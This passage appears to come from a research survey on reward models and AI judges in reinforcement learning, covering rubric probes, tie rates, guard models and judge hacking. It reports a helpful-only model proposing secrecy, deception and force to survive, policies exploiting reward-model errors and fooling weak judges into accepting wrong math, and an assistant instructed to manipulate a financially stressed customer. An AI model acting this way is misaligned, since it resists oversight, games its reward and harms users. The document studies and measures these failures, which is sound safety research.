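The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on dataset answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94.

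The negative correlations don't establish a general rule, because they rest on a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be perfectly accurate but slow to teach. The researchers also note that the correlation varies with the models included. Among the other models, accuracy on the policy's own answers clearly helped. Those that did well on dataset answers but poorly on the policy's own answers trained the policy badly.

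For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. In longer runs, training on the true reward did better. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall again as the policy exploited the model's mistakes (overoptimization). More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given level of true reward with less change to the policy. So which of two feedback providers looks better can depend on when training stops, and a short run may hide the advantage of the more accurate one.

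In another experiment, the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. No single reward model was best for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, raised its own scores the most each time, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with them. Size did not predict accuracy here either. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.5 on the RewardBench benchmark, while two models of 2 and 3 billion scored 88.4 and 90.9.

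### Checking an answer against a list

All these reward models give an answer one overall score. A judge with a rubric instead decides separately whether the answer meets each of a list of criteria written for that question. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $z_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question from RaR-Science, a dataset of science problems, gives the most probable speed of the molecules in a gas and the average distance they travel between collisions, and asks for the average time between collisions. A model divided the distance by the speed and answered $1.88\times10^{-12}$ seconds. This was about 13% too high because the model hadn't first converted the most probable speed to the average speed. The answer met six of the seven grading criteria, including those on the formula, the units and the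 clarity of the derivation. It failed the one on converting the speed and scored 0.773.

If such a list has seven criteria, checking four answers takes 28 judgments for every prompt in training, so a smaller judge saves a lot of computation. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how small the judge can be. They used four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and obtained each model's judgments in three ways.

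The first method was to have the model write its verdict. The second, which the researchers call Logprob, was to ask the model whether the answer meets the criterion and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The judgment is $\sigma(\Delta)$, a number between 0 and 1, where $\Delta$ is the log probability of "Yes" minus the log probability of "No".

The third method was a probe. As a language model reads a text, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Xie and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of the same kind of question and trained a simple linear classifier to predict from it whether the answer met the criterion. They left the language model unchanged. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, both for training the classifier and for measuring all three methods.

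The table gives macro-F1 scores on held-out science questions. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge scores high only if it finds most of the criteria an answer meets and most of those it fails, with few false alarms of either kind.

| Judge's size | Written verdict | Probability of "Yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
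| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest model with a probe did better than the largest model without one. Size also mattered much less with a probe. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the score by 0.20 for written verdicts but only 0.07 for probes. Size also made less difference to probes on a set of general questions, where accuracy weighted by the importance of the criteria rose from 37.0% to 88.8% for written verdicts and from 80.2% to 91.4% for probes.

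When the small models' written verdicts were wrong, they were usually too generous. On the science questions, 33.7% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's verdicts wrongly passed a criterion and 4.2% wrongly failed one. One criterion required an answer about stars to explain that fusion releases energy by converting mass. The answer mentioned only that hydrogen fuses into helium, but the written verdict passed it. The probe marked the criterion as unmet, as GPT-4o had.

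Training explains part of the probe's advantage, because the probe learned from GPT-4o's verdicts and the other two methods didn't. Xie and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the models on those verdicts and having them write verdicts of their own. The fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model got 90.2% right on the general questions, better than the original model's probe. On the science questions it scored 0.708, well below the probe's 0.835. So the small model's hidden states contained information about the science criteria that it didn't reliably express even after fine-tuning.

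The probe needed little training data, reaching 0.805 with 100 questions and 0.834 with 1,000. Its score fell to 0.741 when Xie and colleagues added unfamiliar answers from two other model families, but written verdicts scored only 0.394 on the same answers.

### The policy trained by the small judge

Xie and colleagues then used these judges to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts. They trained new probes for this on GPT-4o's verdicts for 500 answers, which cost about $2.43. GPT-4o scored the trained policies on 100 held-out questions.

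| Judge during training | Policy's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6 billion, probe | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7 billion, probe | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4 billion, probe | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8 billion, probe | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8 billion, written verdicts | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Every judge more than doubled the policy's score, and the best policy was trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The judge that wrote verdicts used 10.7 times as much judging time, about 25 hours compared with 2.3. The whole run took only 26% longer, because many judgments run in parallel and the rest of training also takes time.

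The order of the judges is uncertain because their intervals overlap and the table includes only one run per judge. The intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not the randomness of training. The table is strong evidence that a 1.7-billion-parameter judge can train a much better policy, and weaker evidence that it beats an 8-billion-parameter judge.

The comparison also favors the probes because they learned GPT-4o's standard and GPT-4o graded the result, while the judge that wrote verdicts relied on its prompt. It therefore partly repeats the contrast between trained and prompted labelers. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the best policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained one on 6. This confirms that the policy improved but doesn't compare the judges. The policy also improved from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult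 multiple-choice science questions that doesn't use a rubric.

The 8-billion-parameter probe was the most accurate judge on fixed answers but trained the worst of the five policies. Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of four answers from late in each run. The 8-billion-parameter probe's average reward was 1.000, with an average standard deviation within a group of 0.0005, compared with 0.911 and 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. The larger probe was giving the answers in each group almost identical rewards. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would still have turned differences this small into full-sized updates, whether or not they were meaningful.

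This looks like the slow but accurate reward model of the theorem, though the narrow spread may be an effect of training rather than a cause of slow learning. The researchers measured the spread at the end of training, when the policy might have found answers that the probe wrongly scored as perfect. One of the policy's answers repeated fragments of chat formatting and scored zero with GPT-4o. A measurement from the start of training would show whether the judge never distinguished the answers or the policy learned to fool it. Spread alone can't explain the table, because the judge that wrote verdicts had the widest spread, 0.102, and its policy still scored below the best one.

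### Counting ties

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two rates to measure how often a judge fails to distinguish between answers. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that have identical rewards. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer has the same reward. Such groups provide no learning signal for GRPO.

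Suppose six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 (53.6%) are ties, but the scores are not all equal. GRPO's rescaled values are 0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. The policy learns mainly to avoid the worst answer and learns nothing about which of the six is best.

The researchers trained two policies, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. They used judges of 3 and 20 billion parameters and varied how the judges gave their judgments. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the policies on two medical and two scientific tests. The scores below are averages over both policies and all four tests.

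| How the judge gave its judgments | 3-billion judge | 20-billion judge |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then yes or no | 0.341 | 0.352 |
| Yes or no, then explanation | 0.359 | 0.353 |
| Yes or no only | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.344 | 0.363 |
| All criteria at once | 0.329 | 0.348 |

The larger judge had a small advantage with the usual method, in which a judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. That advantage disappeared when the small judge gave its verdict first. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's faulty explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. The larger judge kept a clear lead when giving ratings or checking the whole rubric at once. Checking the whole rubric at once made the small judge pass more criteria, especially those early in the list.

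Better judgments didn't always lead to better policies. The 20-billion-parameter judge's ratings agreed less with a panel of stronger models than its yes-or-no verdicts did, but the ratings led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons. This could be because ratings produced fewer ties in every setting. The two agreement scores aren't quite comparable, though, because the researchers gave partial credit for ratings close to the panel's average but compared verdicts with the panel's majority.

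The number of ties didn't reliably predict the result either. In one medical experiment, dropping the explanation raised the uniformity rate from 6.2% to 38.8%, but the policy's two scores changed by no more than 0.002. In a scientific experiment, checking all the criteria at once raised the rate from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the scores fell by 0.011 and 0.022. A uniform group wastes a prompt but doesn't teach the policy anything false, so a policy can evidently lose a third of its groups and still learn most of what the remaining groups teach. Ties should be more harmful when they hide the distinctions the policy most needs to learn.

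The judge's size made little difference to how often rewards tied. With the usual method, the 3-billion-parameter judge gave tied rewards for 26–38% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter judge did so for 29–35%.

### Moving the hard thinking into the rubric

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, compared larger judges in *QUBRIC*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter policy three times with the same questions and rubrics, changing only the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results.

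| Judge during training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The smallest judge produced the best policy on two of the three tests. The policy trained by Sonnet 4.6 had no advantage even when Sonnet 4.6 graded it. Sonnet had rewarded longer answers, so more of that policy's answers hit the length limit. On the hard prompts, gains ranged from 1.8 to 3.3 points depending on the judge. That difference isn't negligible, but it didn't favor the more capable judges.

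Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for emotional support in *MICA*. They trained four policies on long conversations with simulated users, using Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 or GLM-4.7 to judge how each reply changed the user's emotional state. The choice of judge changed a policy's average score by at most 2.7 points, and the policy with that largest difference had gained more than 40 points from training. The judges gave different absolute scores but largely agreed on the direction of the emotional change. All three are large models, so the result is better evidence about swapping one capable judge for another than about using a small one.

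*QUBRIC* attributes the small differences to how its criteria were written. A criterion might require that an answer "provides a scientifically accurate explanation" of why water expands when it freezes. To apply it, the judge has to know the explanation. A criterion might instead require the answer to explain that water expands because of hydrogen bonding. The judge then only has to recognize that statement, because the criterion already contains the explanation. *QUBRIC* calls the first kind of criterion presupposing and the second constitutive. The criterion on converting the speed in the gas problem is constitutive, which may be why a judge with 1.7 billion parameters could learn to apply it.

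If constitutive criteria are easier to apply, judges should agree on them more often. The researchers measured four judges' agreement with Claude Sonnet 4 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones. It was higher on constitutive criteria for all four judges, but there were only 59 presupposing judgments, compared with 5,327 constitutive ones.

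Agreement depended on more than capability. When people checked 100 judgments, DeepSeek-V3.1 had wrongly passed 25 criteria and wrongly failed none, while Sonnet 4.6 had wrongly passed 1 and wrongly failed 18. GRPO only compares answers within a group, so a judge that is equally lenient with every answer does limited harm unless it passes the whole group.

Writing constitutive criteria required several capable models. Four of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, first reasoned about each question and answered it. The pipeline extracted the main points from their answers and used them to turn a broad question into a specific scenario. Qwen3-235B then compared a strong model's answer with the policy's and wrote criteria for what the policy had missed.

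This preparation also determined how much the scores could vary. When a model narrowed the questions without the main points, it often referred to documents that the policy couldn't consult. For example, it turned a question about safe testosterone levels into one about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so the rewards were identical and the policy had nothing to learn from. When the model had the main points, it turned the question into a case about an Olympic powerlifter's test results, and 10 of 13 criteria distinguished between the answers.

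A final filter kept only questions on which the untrained policy met between 20% and 50% of the criteria. If a policy meets a yes-or-no criterion with probability $p$, the variance of that criterion's reward is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.16 at 20%, and zero when the policy always passes or always fails. Leaving out the filter lowered the score on hard prompts by 6.8 points. Writing the criteria from the strong model's answer without the policy's lowered it by 5.4. Sonnet 4 graded these runs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those for the three judges, but both drops are several times the largest difference from changing the judge.

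The comparison of judges doesn't test whether training needs a capable model at all, because every judge used criteria that strong models had already produced for what a good answer should contain. The researchers wanted to vary those models too, but thought rebuilding the training data with a different one would be too expensive.

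## Anthropic's preference models for overt harm and for subtle traits

The judges in *QUBRIC* applied detailed criteria prepared by stronger models. Developers often start with only a broad principle, and some of the behavior they want to prevent is harder to recognize than a missing fact. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested how well models of five sizes learned to recognize ordinary harm and subtler traits, such as a stated wish for power. They also compared detailed principles with a general one, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

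### Which model changed size

An Anthropic model trained only to be helpful was asked what it would do if others might take away something essential for its survival. It suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. The work began with answers like this one. The researchers studied what models say because a model's statements could matter once it oversees other systems or plans actions in words. They don't claim that the model wanted to survive.

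Anthropic chose five traits: a model's stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, its tendency to seek risk, and its insistence on having its own identity. For each trait, a language model wrote nearly 20,000 questions, such as "How do you think you could become more powerful?" A response generator answered each question twice. The labeler then compared the two answers using one of four principles written for that trait, such as choosing the answer that showed less desire for power and control. The probabilities it gave the answers became soft labels for training reward models, which Anthropic calls preference models.

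| Role | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Labeler | always 175 billion |
| Response generator | 6.4 billion; 22 and 175 billion in a separate comparison |
| Reward model | 6.4, 13, 22, 52 or 175 billion |
| Policy | 175 billion |

Because the labeler stayed the same, the results by size show what a reward model can learn from a capable labeler's judgments, but not how a smaller labeler would have judged the same answers.

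The team wrote nine versions of the general principle, such as choosing the answer that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". They trained one set of reward models on the same questions and answers as before, so only the principles differed. Another set was trained on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

### Ordinary harm and stated traits

The researchers tested recognition of the traits on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 items. A typical item asks whether the model would make a certain statement. In one, the statement is that it "ought to shape the political and economic world" to serve its own goals. "Yes" is the risky answer and "No" the harmless one. The reward model scores both, and its win rate over $N$ items is

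$$W=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^{\text{harmless}})>r(x_i,y_i^{\text{risky}})\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the harmless answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives a win rate of 0.5, or 0.45 for the survival questions, some of which have several risky answers. The test for ordinary harm used 500 pairs of answers for which four crowd workers had agreed on the more harmless answer.

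Even small reward models trained with the general principle recognized ordinary harm rather well, but they did poorly on most of the traits. On those traits, performance jumped somewhere between 52 and 175 billion parameters instead of rising steadily with size.

| Stated trait | With principles for specific traits | With the general principle |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for survival | easiest trait to recognize | easiest, but still weak below 175 billion |
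| Desire for power, risk-seeking | reasonably good at 52 billion | good only at 175 billion |
| Self-replication, avoiding shutdown, keeping or gaining options, discomfort with lack of power | weaker at 52 billion, good at 175 billion | good only at 175 billion |
| Insistence on self-identity | weaker at 52 billion | about 60% even at 175 billion |

Size alone wasn't enough to do well on the traits. A 175-billion-parameter reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness did significantly worse on them than one of the same size trained with the trait principles. Nobody had labeled ordinary harm for the largest reward model trained on the general principle and the wider set of questions, but it still did better on ordinary harm than the one trained on human labels.

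The contrast between harm and traits may be partly due to differences in the tests. The pairs for ordinary harm contained full answers, and the crowd workers' agreement suggests that most were clear cases. On most of the trait tests, the two answers differed by a single word, whose meaning depended on the statement in the question. A small reward model that had learned to reward a modest tone would find no difference in tone between those answers, but it might still have distinguished between two full answers about power.

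The size of the jump is also uncertain. The researchers tested no model between 52 and 175 billion parameters, and the win rate counts only which answer scores higher. If the answers to many similar items switch rank at about the same model size, a gradual improvement in the scores will look sudden.

Still, the reward models had all learned from the same labels, so the differences between sizes came from the reward models themselves. A similar limit may have affected Google's 2023 test, where an extra-small reward model learned from the labeler's judgments and was then used to train the policy. A small reward model might pass on a large labeler's judgments of obvious harm but not its judgments of subtler traits.

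### What the policies learned

Kundu and colleagues then trained three policies, each with a different 175-billion-parameter reward model. The first combined human labels for helpfulness with AI labels for ordinary harmlessness, as in the original Constitutional AI. The second combined human labels for helpfulness with the general principle, and the third used the general principle alone.

Asked the same question about survival, the policy trained on ordinary harmlessness still suggested hiding the essential thing, making alliances and building its own power. The policy trained on helpfulness and the general principle said it would do nothing deceptive or harmful just to survive. On 65 questions that an earlier model had repeatedly answered badly, training on ordinary harmlessness reduced the problem somewhat, and training on the general principle reduced it much more. Crowd workers found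 the policy trained on helpfulness and the general principle about as helpful as the one trained on ordinary harmlessness, and nearly as harmless. Without the helpfulness labels, training on the general principle made the policy evasive after about 250 steps.

Feedback on overt harm therefore did little to remove subtler traits, even with a very large reward model. The comparison has two weaknesses. One of the team's own trait reward models scored the 65 questions, although separate multiple-choice tests also showed less inclination toward power and survival. The reward models also learned from different kinds of answers, since a 175-billion-parameter model wrote the pairs for ordinary harmlessness and a 6.4-billion-parameter model wrote those for the general principle. The team didn't train policies with the smaller reward models, so it's unknown how much the jump in recognition would have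 changed a policy's behavior.

### Better training data from a smaller model

The size of the model that wrote the answers also mattered. In a separate comparison, reward models of 175 billion parameters learned from answers written by models of 6.4, 22 or 175 billion parameters, with the same questions, principles and labeler. The reward model trained on the smallest model's answers consistently did best. With answers from the largest model, the jump in reward model performance at 175 billion parameters mostly disappeared, because even the largest reward model never became very good at recognizing the traits.

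Kundu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's answers were more diverse. As a hypothetical example, suppose each model is asked how it would like to become more influential. The small model might list ways to gain influence in one answer and deny any such wish in another, so the labeler can judge the answers by their meaning. The large model might write two polite denials that differ only in wording. The labeler then has to choose based on style, and the reward model may learn that style instead of the trait.

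If so, the difference between the two answers matters here, as it did for Geng and colleagues, and even a capable labeler can't create that difference. Sampling more randomly from the largest generator had a negligible effect, which the researchers attribute to the wording becoming more varied without the ideas doing so. They call their explanation tentative and didn't measure the diversity of ideas directly.

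### Recognizing harm without training

The earlier *Constitutional AI* experiments did compare labelers of different sizes, using 438 pairs of answers that tested helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models already chose the better answer well over 90% of the time on 221 older pairs, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle forms of harm. In some of these, an evasive reply counted as worse than one that was both harmless and helpful.

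Accuracy rose with model size, and the larger models were much more accurate when they reasoned before choosing. Averaging five rounds of reasoning improved accuracy slightly more. The researchers expected models above 52 billion parameters to rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. Larger models were also better at identifying harmful behavior in 254 conversations that people had rated as clearly harmful or clearly ethical.

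These labelers relied on instructions and a few examples, while the small reward models that later recognized ordinary harm had trained on nearly 100,000 labeled pairs. As with the labelers of helpfulness, training probably made size less important. The experiments measured only how well the labelers chose, and didn't use labelers of different sizes to train otherwise identical policies.

### Small safety models since 2023

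Current models need far fewer than 175 billion parameters to recognize overt harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes three sizes of a guard model that classifies users' requests and assistants' answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a guard misses harmful texts or flags harmless ones.

| Test | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
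|---|---|---|---|
| English requests | 88.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 |
| English answers | 82.0 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese requests | 80.8 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Requests in 40 languages | 74.8 | 81.6 | 85.0 |

The largest model's advantage is only about two points in English but ten across many languages. Another model family, described in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), scored 83.6 at 0.6 billion parameters and 88.4 at 8 billion on a multilingual test. A small guard may detect harm well in English but miss it in languages it handles less well.

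The small Qwen guards also depended on larger models for difficult judgments. They learned from 1.19 million examples, many of them labeled by a vote among models with up to 235 billion parameters.

The classifier can be even smaller if it reads the internal states of a larger model. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a classifier with 12.6 million parameters read the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It reached an F1 score of 82.7 on a test of harmful answers, compared with 84.4 for a 7-billion-parameter guard model. As with the probes that Xie and colleagues trained, the larger model had already done most of the processing needed to understand the text.

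Qwen's researchers also used their 4-billion-parameter guard as a judge to train a policy of the same size with reinforcement learning. They tried a reward for safety alone and one that also counted helpfulness and penalized refusals. The results below are for answers without a written reasoning phase, on a test set of mostly harmful requests.

| Reward | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard (7 billion) | Refused |
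|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Safety, helpfulness and few refusals | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

A small judge was therefore enough to make the policy much safer. The refusal rate was high because the reward always counted a refusal as safe, and a larger guard using the same rule would have rewarded refusals too. The two evaluators differ by almost 12 points on the last policy. Qwen3-235B may have found subtler harm that both small guards missed, or it may have applied a stricter standard.

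Small models can have more trouble with the other parts of the training pipeline than with giving feedback. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the Constitutional AI recipe with Llama 3-8B. The success rate of attacks fell by 40.8%, but helpfulness fell by 9.8% and the final model showed signs of collapse. Zhang suspects that a small model's own answers are too poor for it to learn from.

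Parameter counts from 2023 don't apply to models trained on newer data with newer methods. ShieldGemma-27B, a guard from 2024, scored 70.0 on the English requests, 18 points below the smallest Qwen guard. Among the reward models in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), one with 2 billion parameters scored 74.0 on harmlessness, but two with 8 billion scored 89.0 and 90.9, better than two with 27 billion. A larger model also doesn't help when the training data lack the right cases. In *AgentHazard* (2026), all three Qwen guards flagged only 15–17% of harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps.

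### Manipulation, deception and sycophancy

For subtler properties, specialized training can also matter more than size. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied shopping and service assistants with instructions that customers can't see. In one example, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The assistant, instructed to promote the voucher, used the customer's money worries as a reason to take the voucher.

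The researchers used two models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, to label whether a sales push exploited something the customer had disclosed. They then trained classifiers with fewer than half a billion parameters each on about 5,250 labeled replies. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small trained classifiers, reply only | 79% |
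| Small trained classifiers, reply and customer's message | 82–83% |
| Prompted models of 7 to 14 billion parameters | 52–53% |
| GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash, prompted | 62% |

As in other comparisons of trained and prompted judges, the trained classifiers had the advantage of learning the labelers' standard. They missed exploitation more often when the customer really was vulnerable, possibly because comforting and manipulative sentences share many words.

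The classifiers transferred well to assistants built on unfamiliar models, but less well to unfamiliar user weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on three kinds of disclosure, such as anxiety and lack of money, and tested them on a fourth. The probability that a classifier scored an exploitative reply above a harmless push was 73%, compared with 84% when an equally large training set included all four kinds. Reinforcement learning with such a classifier as the judge might therefore teach a policy the forms of manipulation missing from the classifier's training data.

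Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a detector could tell that a push came from a hidden instruction. When the assistant was told to conceal its goal, two people were right on only 56% and 66% of a small sample, and a classifier trained on openly pursued goals was right on 58% of the same sample. But classifiers trained on concealed goals found enough evidence in the text to rank an instructed push above an uninstructed one about 95% of the time.

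Other results on subtle properties are mixed. *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation* (2025) found that larger prompted models weren't notably better at detecting mental manipulation, but fine-tuning improved a smaller model. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), however, GPT-4o was about ten points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini at judging deception. Classifiers that read a model's internal states also did better when that model was larger.

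Capable judges often disagree about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on at least one of three labels in about a fifth of cases. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four large judges all agreed on only 70% of conversations. Some of these cases may have no clear answer, in which case a larger judge's verdict would be different but no better.

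None of these studies repeats Anthropic's test of stated desires for power or survival with current models. The 2023 result is good evidence that subtle traits can be harder for a reward model to learn than obvious harm, but it doesn't show how large a reward model has to be today. A new test would train reward models of several sizes from one current model family on the same labels, use full answers for both harm and traits, and then train a policy with each reward model.

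### Specific rules and general principles

The size needed also depended on the principle used to produce the labels. With the same questions, answers and labeler, a 52-billion-parameter reward model learned to recognize a desire for power reasonably well from labels based on the trait principles, but not from labels based on the general one. The reward model is never shown the principle, so the difference must come from the labels.

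Suppose an AI says it wants to keep as many options open as possible. If the principle is about power, the labeler only has to recognize that options are a form of power. The labels then closely follow the desire for control expressed in the answers, which a reward model can learn. If the principle is about the good of humanity, the labeler also has to consider what might happen if an AI with many options resisted correction. The reward model is trained on the label without this reasoning, so it has to learn to predict judgments that depend on consequences the answers don't mention.

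The rubric criteria in *QUBRIC* worked similarly, because each criterion contained the required knowledge. Experiments with 8-billion-parameter models in *C3AI* (2025) also suggest that models follow specific, negative principles such as "Avoid harmful content" more easily than abstract, positive ones such as "Benefit humanity".

A specific rule can still be hard to apply if it is badly written. One of Anthropic's principles for self-identity favored answers showing more belief in the continuity of identity, while another favored answers that avoided implying any persistent identity. The labeler received one of them at random for each pair of answers, so similar answers could get opposite labels.

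Specific rules also cover less than a general principle. Someone had to think of each trait in advance and write separate questions and rules for it. The largest reward model trained on these trait principles generalized to some traits outside its training, including narcissism and psychopathy, but it was worse at recognizing ordinary harm than models of the same size trained on the general principle.

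A general principle covers cases nobody foresaw, but it leaves more of the decision to the labeler. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges and training data to precedent. When rules and precedents allow several outcomes, a judge has to fall back on values such as justice. A labeler told only to choose what is best for humanity has to rely on such values far more often than one given a specific rule. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because the labeler's idea of what is good for humanity depends on the culture, language and period of the text it learned from.

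## Judging whether an answer is correct

The answer to a sum doesn't depend on culture or period, unlike an idea of what is good for humanity. A judge can still misjudge an answer, because a wrong solution may look as good as a right one until someone works through the problem. In an experiment from October 2026, a policy kept its skill or lost most of it depending on which judge was used.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a public set of school math problems. Wang first trained each policy to imitate 2,000 worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning using GRPO without a KL penalty. The judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer. The reward increased with the probability the judge assigned to "Yes" relative to "No" when asked whether the final answer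 was correct.

Before reinforcement learning, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy solved 33% of 200 new problems. The table shows the results after 150 steps, averaged over two to four runs per judge.

| Judge | Problems solved | Answers accepted before training | Answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% | 47% | 58% |
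| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 11% | 60% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30% | 60% | 88% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 21% | 59% | 94% |
| None (reward for true answers) | 32% | – | – |

With the smallest Qwen judge, the policy lost most of its ability, and the judge came to accept everything the policy wrote. The largest Qwen judge prevented this loss but didn't detectably improve the policy. The average gain in accuracy was at most 3.7 percentage points in each of the 12 combinations of policy and judge.

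To test whether the policies could improve under the training recipe at all, Wang also rewarded correct answers directly. On a larger test of 500 problems, this raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 9.6. That policy could therefore improve under the recipe, although it had not done so when judges supplied the reward. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the recipe may explain why it made no progress under a judge. The recipe does not explain why it lost accuracy under a judge, because it kept its accuracy when correct answers were rewarded directly.

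Accuracy measured during training can overstate how much a policy has improved. A policy picks its words partly at random during training, and the accuracy of these samples rose at first under most judges. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's samples became 23 points more accurate within 50 steps. But when that policy always chose its most likely next word, its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. It had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favored.

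### A fluent wrong sum

In one of the problems, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The question is how many they drew altogether. The larger policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave this solution a score of 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

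The answer's plan is right, its steps are in order, and every number is correct except the last. Only someone who redoes the addition will notice the mistake, and the judge had to answer at once, without writing out any working. Unlike an insult or a dangerous instruction, the error can't be seen just by reading the answer.

Most of the accepted mistakes were ordinary ones like this. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked wrong, 127 had a wrong plan, 54 an arithmetic slip and 28 a misread quantity. The policies hadn't learned to pad their answers either, since accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than rejected ones. A filter for length or odd phrases would have caught very few of the accepted wrong answers.

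### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

A policy might fool its judge quickly because the judge is poor at the task, or because the judge isn't far enough ahead of the policy. If only the judge's skill matters, a good judge will stay useful as policies improve, but if it has to stay well ahead of the policy, even a good judge will eventually be too weak.

Wang measured a judge's skill before training as its AUC, the probability that it scores a correct answer from the policy above a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The capability gap compares this with the policy's accuracy on a common scale:

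$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}-\log\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

The measure of success in fooling the judge starts from the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If it is $\text{FPR}_0$ before training, the fooled fraction is

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge's false positive rate has not changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. For the small policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the false positive rate rose from 0.27 to 0.86, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.8.

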